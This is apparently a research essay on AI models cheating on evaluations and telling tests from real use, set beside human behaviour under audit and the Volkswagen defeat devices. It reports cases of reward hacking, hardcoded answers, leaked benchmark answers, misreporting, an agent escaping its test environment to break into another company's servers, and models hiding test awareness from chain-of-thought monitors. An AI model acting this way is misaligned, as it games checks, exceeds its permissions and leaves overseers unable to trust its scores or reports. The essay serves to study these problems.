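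How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. On one set of research tasks, it cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%), including all 21 runs of one task. On a larger set of software tasks, METR found cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). In the first set, o3 could read its scoring program, which makes a weakness easier to find and may also have given it the idea of cheating. Those tasks may also have been harder.

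METR found the cases in two ways. On the research tasks, it looked for impossibly good scores, then read every run of the tasks where it had found cheating. This turned up many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced such scores. Most of the software tasks were pass or fail, so no score stood out. For these, METR had another model flag suspicious transcripts for people to check. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, the methods together found five cases, but only two were found by both. There were probably others that neither method caught.

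o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests. METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning had rewarded similar tricks during training, and the habit carried over to tasks that looked alike. Nor did o3 always misunderstand what people wanted. METR took one of its plans for cheating and asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes".

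METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one person who exploited a task the way the models do. But a few people started their clocks late, a much easier way to cheat that isn't available to the models.

### What counts as cheating

Testers have to define exploits before they can count them. NIST, the US standards agency, published a definition in late 2025 that does not depend on what the model knew or intended. If a model solves a task in a way the evaluator did not intend, the score no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to measure, whether or not the model broke a rule. The score is also unfair to any model that kept to the spirit of the task.

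By that definition, looking up the answers is cheating even when nobody has forbidden it. NIST cites Scale AI, a company that caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. When the company blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance dropped by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found information about later versions of the software in the project's records.

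The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower definition, which requires the model to go outside the task's scope or break its rules. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers, but it may use only the permitted routes and enter only the permitted system. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), another model read the full record of each attempt and marked any cheating. AISI tuned this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had already found, but it can still miss some cheating, so the resulting rates are minimums.

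Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked the machine they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. NIST cites an earlier study, *ImpossibleBench*, in which more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

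AISI then asked the models what they had done. They did not consistently admit to the cheating, and called it wrong less than half the time. Often they described the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. Their chains of thought were not much more help. Many never mentioned the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A year earlier, METR had found o3's reasoning much more informative. METR wrote a classifier for reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. The flagged passages were what METR was looking for.

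AISI reads the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not raised any of the published scores. Reading them is slow and may get harder as models find less obvious ways to cheat.

### One model, three scores

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden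 code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | too long for the tasks to measure |

Each method makes a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which must be wrong for at least some tasks, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that an answer obtained by cheating is as good as an honest solution.

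METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from GPT-5.6 Sol's other results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes 270 hours hard to believe. OpenAI had the right to review METR's page before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR was partly reassured because the cheating was fairly blatant and OpenAI had caught and reported similar behaviour inside the company. It thinks OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if bad behaviour suddenly dropped, because the next model might only have learned to hide it.

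### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a few weeks after METR published those figures, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on models it had made less likely to refuse such work. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

OpenAI was slow to notice the escape. Reuters reported that the agent first tried to get out around 9 July and was inside Hugging Face's systems from the 11th to the 13th. Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI found the escape in its own records only that weekend. The two companies first spoke around the 20th.

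A similar, smaller incident happened at AISI, which had mistakenly made one of its tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

### Are the instructions to blame?

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said the model in the Hugging Face attack had done what it was asked to do. The same objection applies to much of the evidence on cheating. A tester who gives a model an impossible task, or tells it to get the highest score without saying how, may be at fault.

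For short programming problems, the objection is largely right. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 such problems, along with test files that they could read and change. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. One asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the simplest input the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. OpenAI's agent wrote the expected answers into its program on four of the nine faulty problems and one of the other 145. Anthropic's did so on three of the nine and three of the 145, and Google's on two of the nine and none of the 145. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference in rates is large.

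On about a fifth of the sound problems, Anthropic's agent also wrote programs that solved only part of the problem. One worked properly on small inputs and printed 0 for all the large ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually right. This behavior is harder to classify. Gabor and colleagues call it undesirable but don't count it as reward hacking. A student who works out the first half of a question and guesses the rest is doing much the same, although a teacher can see where the student's working stops.

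*ImpossibleBench* tested how instructions affect cheating. It took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description, so a program could pass only by ignoring the description. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions. When stricter instructions told it to stop and report any test that looked wrong, the rate fell to 1%. For o3, the same change cut the rate from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told the models to "pass all tests", which makes the cheating partly excusable, but they also forbade changing the tests.

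Clear instructions helped much less on longer tasks based on SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of these under strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones, and Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell only from 55% to 50%. METR found something similar with o3 on one of its research tasks, where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat" to the prompt, and it was 95% when o3 was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. When o3 was told that scientists would use the program in Alzheimer's research, the rate was 70%. Each wording was tested in only 20 runs, so a difference of two or three runs could easily be chance, but none of the wordings came close to stopping o3 from planning to cheat.

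Unlike the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, these could be done honestly, and the instructions were clear. An impossible task can explain why a model looks for another way to succeed, but the model could also stop and report that the task is broken. The strict instructions required this, and GPT-5 nearly always did it on the short problems.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task. The public version of the test names the system to attack and requires the model to use a particular flaw in it, so attacking another company's servers is well outside the task. However, OpenAI has not published the instructions it used, which could have been different. It also hasn't disclosed how much of its usual safety training those models had received. The attack is therefore much better evidence that OpenAI failed to contain and watch its models than that the training doesn't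 work.

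## How do people and organisations behave when they are being watched?

Hospitals and shops offer better evidence than school tests of how people behave when they are watched only some of the time, because pupils know when they are sitting an exam. Inspectors see a small part of the work that hospital and shop staff do each year, and in a few studies researchers managed to record the rest. People generally did better while someone was watching. Some of the differences were large, such as a threefold rise in hand-cleaning, and others were small but important, such as one fewer death per 800 or so hospital patients.

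### What people can do and what they usually do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests that employers give job applicants into two kinds. A test of *maximum performance* shows how well people do at their best. A test of *typical performance* investigates "not what the person can do but what he does", Cronbach wrote in his textbook (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*).

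In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the distinction between maximum and typical performance to work. They argued that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to sustain the effort only briefly. Nearly everyone tries hard under those conditions, so differences in their performance mostly reflect ability. On an ordinary day, the differences also reflect how much effort each person chooses to make.

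Researchers used electronic till records to measure how fast supermarket cashiers processed goods on ordinary shifts, when the cashiers were not thinking about being measured. They also asked the cashiers to do their best and openly timed them on a standard load of groceries. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that the two measures correlated only slightly, so the fastest cashiers in the trial were often not the fastest on a normal day.

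Later studies of many kinds of work, taken together, found a correlation of about 0.42 between how well people do in an open trial and how well they do in everyday work. If both measures follow bell curves, about 64% of the people who do better than average in the trial will also do better than average in everyday work, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Sackett warned in 2007 that few studies had compared the two on the same task, at the same time and with equally reliable measures, so part of the gap may come from how researchers measured it.

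There is also some direct evidence that effort is responsible. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had 138 students spend an hour and a half on the dull task of looking up prices on two retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, the students tried harder, and their results depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill. Klehe and Latham found much the same when business students anonymously rated their classmates' teamwork. Ability and motivation both predicted how well the students worked with others over the term, but only ability predicted how well they did in a short period of maximum performance.

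Employers choose people by tests taken under maximum conditions but want good work under typical ones. Cascio and Aguinis think this mismatch partly explains why selection methods rarely account for more than a quarter of the variation in job performance.

AI testers make a similar distinction between a *capability test*, which measures what a model can do, and a *propensity test*, which measures what it tends to do. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write a working program should want its best effort. But the model's best behaviour is the wrong thing to measure to find out how honest it usually is.

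### Washing hands for the auditor

Hospitals send auditors onto the wards to count how often staff clean their hands when they should. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) examined how the auditors' presence affects hand cleaning. For eight months, an electronic system in two units of a teaching hospital recorded every use of soap and hand rub and tracked where the auditors were.

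Hospital staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of the auditor's sight at the same time and 1.07 times for the visible dispensers a week earlier. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the increase came with the auditor and not from auditors happening to visit busy corridors at busy times. Inside patients' rooms, the rate did not change significantly.

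The system counted how often people cleaned their hands but not how often they should have, so it could not give the true rate of compliance. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, tried to estimate that rate for an intensive care unit in Germany. On ten mornings, a trained student openly observed staff in the unit and recorded that they cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions the World Health Organization specifies. Wi-Fi-connected dispensers showed that staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour while the student watched, and 2.6 times in the same rooms on other days.

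Rahe and colleagues call this a 24% reduction and conclude that the true rate was about 53%. Their arithmetic looks wrong, since a drop from 3.9 to 2.6 is a reduction of a third, which would put the true rate nearer 47%. Either estimate holds only if the extra hand-cleaning happened on occasions that called for it.

The effect ended as soon as the student left. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also found that it was brief. Rahe and colleagues point out that the staff evidently knew what to do, because they did it when they were observed, so more training would probably not help. Staff used almost the same amount of hand rub each time, 2.9 millilitres with the student present and 2.8 without. This may be because the student was not scoring the amount, or because it was already close to the recommended dose.

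Hospital staff may learn from colleagues that an auditor is present. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, an infection-control specialist described a nurse getting up to warn colleagues in the next room: "they're out there observing. Wash your hands". Some hospitals recruited student auditors whom staff would not recognise, but this worked for only about a month.

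Some evidence suggests that being watched makes little difference. *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance* cites a review of more than 60 studies in intensive care, which found similar compliance whether observers worked openly or in secret. The review compared different studies, so differences between the hospitals could hide an effect, and staff may have noticed some of the secret observers. Srigley's comparison of the same dispensers a few minutes apart is much stronger evidence of an effect. The size of the effect is less certain, and *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* lists earlier estimates from 7 to 34 percentage points.

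### A week with the inspectors

A study of hospital inspections suggests that watching staff can benefit patients, although handwashing done for an auditor may do little for them.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that fails can lose its accreditation and, in the worst case, close. The lack of warning prevents the hospital from preparing for a particular date, but the visit lasts a week and, as AcademyHealth points out, everybody who works there knows that it is happening.

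*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients who happened to arrive at a hospital during an unannounced inspection with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after. It used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, covering about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the other weeks. Patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex and reason for admission, as would be expected if the timing of inspections was unrelated to who fell ill.

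| Share of patients who died within 30 days | Inspection weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 (−0.74 to −0.03) |

A difference of 0.12 points comes to about 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in inspection weeks. The interval nearly reaches zero, so the true number could be much smaller. The researchers also checked the result by randomly assigning false inspection dates to the hospitals 1,000 times. The fall in deaths was bigger for the real dates than for 99.5% of the false sets.

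Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital did not change significantly, and neither did the rate of a common hospital infection or two standard measures of patient safety. *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School news article by Miller, reports that the effect did not seem tied to anything the inspectors concentrate on, and that the researchers suspected staff were more vigilant in general. If so, this differs from a pupil drilling for an exam. The patients really were better off during the inspection, though the inspectors would still be wrong to assume that they had seen a normal week.

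### What happened at Hawthorne

Hospital researchers call all this the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. In the usual story, engineers there in the 1920s made the lights brighter and output rose, then made them dimmer and output rose again. The workers were supposedly responding to the attention rather than the light.

The data do not support the story. Most people thought the records of the lighting experiments had been lost, but the economists Steven Levitt and John List found some of them and published a new analysis in 2011. The engineers had usually changed the lighting on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, and output was higher on Monday than on Saturday. But output also tended to rise from Saturday to Monday in weeks when nobody had touched the lights. Levitt and List found no sign of the dramatic pattern in the story, and only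 weak hints that the experiments affected the workers at all.

A later experiment at the factory followed five women who assembled telephone relays in a separate room. Their output rose over several years as the company varied their breaks and hours. But the company had also changed how it paid them, and partway through it replaced two of the five, whom it considered uncooperative, with more productive workers. The economist Stephen Jones reanalysed the figures in 1992 and found little or no evidence of a Hawthorne effect.

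The evidence for the Hawthorne effect is stronger in hospitals than in the factory it was named after. According to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of being observed regarding hygiene routines*, researchers define the effect inconsistently and agree on little more than that people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them.

### Guessing what the observer wants

People who know they are being watched may still have to work out what the observer wants to see. A volunteer in a psychology experiment has to do this, whereas a nurse already knows what a hand-hygiene auditor wants.

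The psychiatrist Martin Orne showed around 1960 how hard volunteers will try to be good subjects. He wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, so he gave them about 2,000 sheets, each covered with 224 sums. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before they did. Orne then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next, and they carried on for hours. When asked why, they said it must be a test of endurance or something similar.

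Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues from which participants infer what a study is about and what it is supposed to find. They include rumours about the experiment, the wording of the instructions and the equipment in the room. In 1964 Orne and Karl Scheibe tested whether such cues could produce a result on their own. At the time, psychologists were reporting that people became confused and distressed when cut off from sights and sounds. Orne and Scheibe left volunteers alone for a few hours in the same ordinary, well-lit room. Some had first answered questions about their medical history and signed a form releasing the hospital from liability, and had a "panic button" to press if they could not go on. The others were told that they were only there for comparison. The first group showed more of the expected symptoms.

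People respond to such cues for different reasons. Orne's volunteers seem to have wanted to help science, whereas job applicants want to be hired. Applicants can easily slant their answers on most personality questionnaires, since anyone can guess how an employer would like them to respond to "I finish what I start". In 2006 Scott Birkeland and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher than other people on conscientiousness and emotional stability. On extraversion, which fewer employers need, the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Applicants may really differ from other people, but it would be odd if they differed most on exactly the traits that employers value most. Language models also tend to answer such questionnaires in ways that make them look good.

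Some psychologists doubt that faking on personality tests matters much in hiring. In 2007 Joyce Hogan, Paul Barrett and Robert Hogan reported on more than 5,000 people who reapplied to an employer six months after it had rejected them. They had good reason to change their answers, yet on any one scale only about 5% of them improved by more than chance would explain. This shows that few people substantially change their answers after a rejection, but their first answers may not have been candid, because they wanted the job then too.

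Several early studies also found that flattering answers predicted job performance about as well as candid ones. That could happen if most applicants exaggerate by similar amounts, which would preserve their ranking, just as contamination preserved the ranking of many older AI models. Exaggeration is a bigger problem for an employer who hires only the top few, because the biggest exaggerators tend to rank near the top.

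### The cars that recognised a laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest case of different behaviour under test. The cars, sold in the United States, met the limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, in laboratory tests. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Software in the cars turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced their effectiveness in all normal driving. Regulators announced the case in September 2015 and said that the software was in four-cylinder models from 2009 to 2015 (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

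In a laboratory emissions test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds without needing to steer. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official notice of violation, which lists what the software checked: the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. No single reading would identify a test, since a car on a straight motorway also goes a long time without much steering, but together the readings closely matched the official procedure. That procedure was public and never varied, so Volkswagen's engineers could look up what readings a test would produce.

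Volkswagen had a reason to turn down the emissions controls after the test. Depending on the model, the controls used extra fuel or a urea solution that owners would have had to top up more often. Running them all the time would have let the cars pass without cheating, but it would also have made them less attractive to buyers.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that emissions were too high both in older models and in newer ones that cleaned their exhaust by a different method. A single faulty part was therefore an unlikely explanation.

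The road tests showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a repair that had little effect. Regulators then refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015, more than a year after the road tests, Volkswagen admitted to the software.

### A cue, a separate response and a gain

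Three conditions recur in these cases: the person or machine can tell that a test is going on, can behave differently while it lasts, and stands to gain by doing so.

When one of these conditions is missing, the effect mostly disappears. Staff in Srigley's hospital cleaned their hands no more often in patients' rooms, where they could not see the auditor. The nurses in Germany did not use noticeably more hand rub each time, and would have gained nothing by it because nobody was scoring the amount. The condition people most easily overlook is that whoever or whatever is being tested must be able to behave differently only during the test. A nurse can clean her hands for an hour and then stop, and a car can turn down its controls when a test ends, but a pupil cannot know more words on the day of the exam than on the day after. Being watched can make the pupil try harder, but this raises the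 score only as far as the pupil's vocabulary allows. Observation therefore distorts tests of what people usually do much more than tests of what they know.

A simple cue can be enough to change behaviour. Volkswagen's software used a few sensor readings, and the nurses needed only to recognise a face. The person or system responding to the cue does not have to understand why it matters. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the link between cue and response into the cars. Such a link could also form without anyone planning it, if good behaviour brought rewards during tests that it did not bring at other times.

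## Can AI models tell a test from real use, and how do they learn to?

A language model can look for clues to a test in every word of its task, so it has far more evidence than Volkswagen's software had. When asked, the leading models of 2026 can usually tell a test from real use, and newer models do it better than older ones. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. How often a model notices a test without being asked is much harder to measure, because different methods give different answers.

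*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for detecting whether a model recognizes a test into three groups. Researchers can ask the model whether an interaction is a test, search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested, or train a *probe*. A probe is a simple classifier that works from the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while it runs.

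### Asking the model

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a transcript from a test as more likely to be a test than one from real use. Zech's team had scored their X-ray program with the same measure, called AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5.

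The best model scored 0.83 overall at telling tests from real use, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that people scored about 0.92 overall. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) calls this a simple human baseline, so people who know AI tests well might do better.

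Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark from 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The 0.89 is not directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025, because the transcripts and questions were different. Needham's team picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and put them to every model, while Li's team picked up to five for each model from a list of 20.

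Whether a model classes a transcript as a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. It classed at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the motivation behind the task, but over 89% of the same transcripts when asked about the task's origin. Both answers are defensible, because a real bug is still a practical problem after someone puts it in a benchmark.

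The models' ratings also depended on which model had written the replies in a transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving various models, and all six rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none. Some of the models' apparent skill at spotting tests may therefore come from recognising a style, much as the X-ray program recognised the hospital.

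Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to identify tests when asked as an upper bound on its ability to do so unprompted, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed spontaneously. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Reading the chain of thought

Asking a model about testing may itself suggest that it is being tested, so researchers use a second model to search its chain of thought for unprompted mentions of testing. Anthropic noticed an early case without such a search. In 2024, while looking for a fact in a long text, its Claude 3 Opus wrote that an out-of-place passage might have been inserted "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

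Such remarks are now very common on some tests. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI used six models to compare a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

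Tests make up a tiny share of all use, so even with a low rate of false alarms, a model that suspects it is being tested would usually be wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model suspects a test in 70% of test conversations and 1% of real ones. Only about one in 15 of its suspicions would be correct.

Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months, according to a research lab cited in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the lab as Neo Research and two of the models as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

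A model's chain of thought can show that it suspected a test, but a model may also suspect one without mentioning it. AISI's tests of two successive Claude models, which Donnelly and colleagues cite from Anthropic, show how far such remarks can diverge from another measure of test awareness.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
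| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anthropic did not conclude that the newer model was much less aware of tests, although its chains of thought alone would have suggested this. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the blog LessWrong, quotes the company's warning that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The commentary predicts that later models will mention tests even less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because they will recognize tests too easily to need to reason about them.

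Two earlier models showed a milder version of the same pattern. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI staff gave models simulated research work with opportunities to sabotage it. When the models reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet when asked to pick out the tests, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet on some of the material and about equal on the rest. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not see its chain of thought.

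Testers have nevertheless relied on models' remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. If the model had noticed the tests just as often but not mentioned them, the evaluator would not have had this reason to decline.

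### Looking inside the model

A probe could in principle detect what a model leaves unsaid. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair were about the same task, but one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers recorded the activations *a* at the end of each prompt and averaged the differences:

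*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(real user) − *a*(evaluator)].

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. They scored a new prompt by measuring how far its activations lay along that direction. A higher score meant that the prompt more closely resembled real use than a test.

They tried this on six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, using questions from an honesty benchmark as the tests and real chats as examples of use. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer gets its own probe. Each model's best probe had an AUROC above 0.7. Probes on some layers did worse than chance, so reporting only the best one makes the method look slightly better than it is. However, probes in random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

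Heidari and colleagues then found that the models mostly did not mention being tested when answering the prompts that the probe rated as most test-like. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0, and the correlation between these grades and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19 in all six models.

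That correlation is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the models mentioned tests so rarely. If a share *p* of answers mentions a test and the probe ranks all of them above the rest, the rank correlation is still only about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)). The models showed some sign of awareness in between 0.17% and 6.1% of their answers, so perfect agreement would have given a correlation of about 0.07 at the lowest rate and 0.41 at the highest. The comparison of the two Claude models is much better evidence that how well a model recognizes tests can differ from how often it mentions them.

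The direction *v* has some influence on what models write. Heidari and colleagues added it to a model's activations as the model ran, a technique called *steering*. In three of the four models they steered, steering towards the test side raised the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The fourth gave irregular results and often returned nothing.

Devbunova doubts that probes detect testing itself. Benchmark questions have a rigid format that real requests usually lack, so a probe trained on both may learn to detect the format. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova took real user requests and had a model rewrite them as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. A probe trained in the usual way classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, made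 almost no difference.

When Devbunova trained the probe on both formats for both purposes, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test item. The perfect score is suspicious because the conversational items were the opening lines of ordinary dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, and little in them would reveal a test. The probe may have learned to recognise that collection of dialogues, so the results are only tentative evidence that better training data would solve the problem.

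Heidari's pairs of prompts avoid the format problem because both prompts in a pair look alike. But the honesty questions and real chats the team tested the probe on still differed in style, topic and length. The experiment also used only one kind of probe, so it provides little evidence about other ways of reading activations.

To check whether a method can identify silent recognition in a particular answer, researchers need to know whether the model recognised the test. To get a good indication of this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to write nothing about tests in its chain of thought. They then tried ten probes, 22 variants of a technique that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None could reliably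 predict the section sign.

Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues. It put the sign on 99.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions but only 5% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark, so it was mostly reacting to questions that looked like an exam. The task was harder in one way, because the researchers had built every method on the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have changed how the new model represents tests internally.

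### What gives a test away

Needham's team sorted models' explanations for suspecting a test into categories, which Singh and Chaudhary (2026) applied to six small models in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*. Some explanations pointed to the format, such as multiple-choice options or stiff wording. Others pointed to invented details like a fake website, to a benchmark the model remembered, or to the apparent purpose of the request.

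Format and invented details accounted for more than 90% of the explanations in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% in models with around 12 billion, where remembered benchmarks and apparent purpose made up about 35%. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each piece of the prompt had influenced two of the models. The most influential 5% of the pieces produced about 70% of the effect in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger, as one would expect if the larger model took in more of the context.

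An agent can find signs of a test in its tools as well as its prompt, because the tester usually simulates those tools. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, its stronger models notice inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Replaying a real conversation does not fully solve this, since a simulated tool may return something that contradicts the rest of the conversation. OpenAI adds that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

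Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. They collected real programming sessions from their own institute and had models do similar work in a simulated environment. When shown a real session and a simulated one, most models picked out the simulation less than half the time, and the best did so 62% of the time. The same environment was much easier to recognise as simulated when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. The models often described that situation as unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

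More realistic tools cannot remove that clue. Souly and colleagues argue that the clue might not matter if the same kind of task also came up in real use, because the model would be just as likely to classify it as a test there. The argument is sound for tasks that do come up in real use, but many of the dangerous situations that testers simulate do not yet occur there.

### The model that identified its benchmark

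In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of more than 1,200 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. While researching one question, it came to suspect that it was being tested, worked out which benchmark the question came from, and used that to get the answer instead of finding the facts.

No one had asked the model whether this was a test. The questions were probably one of the things that made it suspicious, since they ask for an obscure fact that fits several oddly specific clues, and few people phrase a request like that. As with the Hugging Face attack, the model could act on its suspicion because it had internet access.

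The effect on the score was small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an improved search for cheating flagged 11 unintended solutions in the version of the test where several agents worked together. The count includes every kind of unintended solution, so the model may not have identified the benchmark in all 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again. The model got 8 of the 11 right without cheating, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

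### Metagaming

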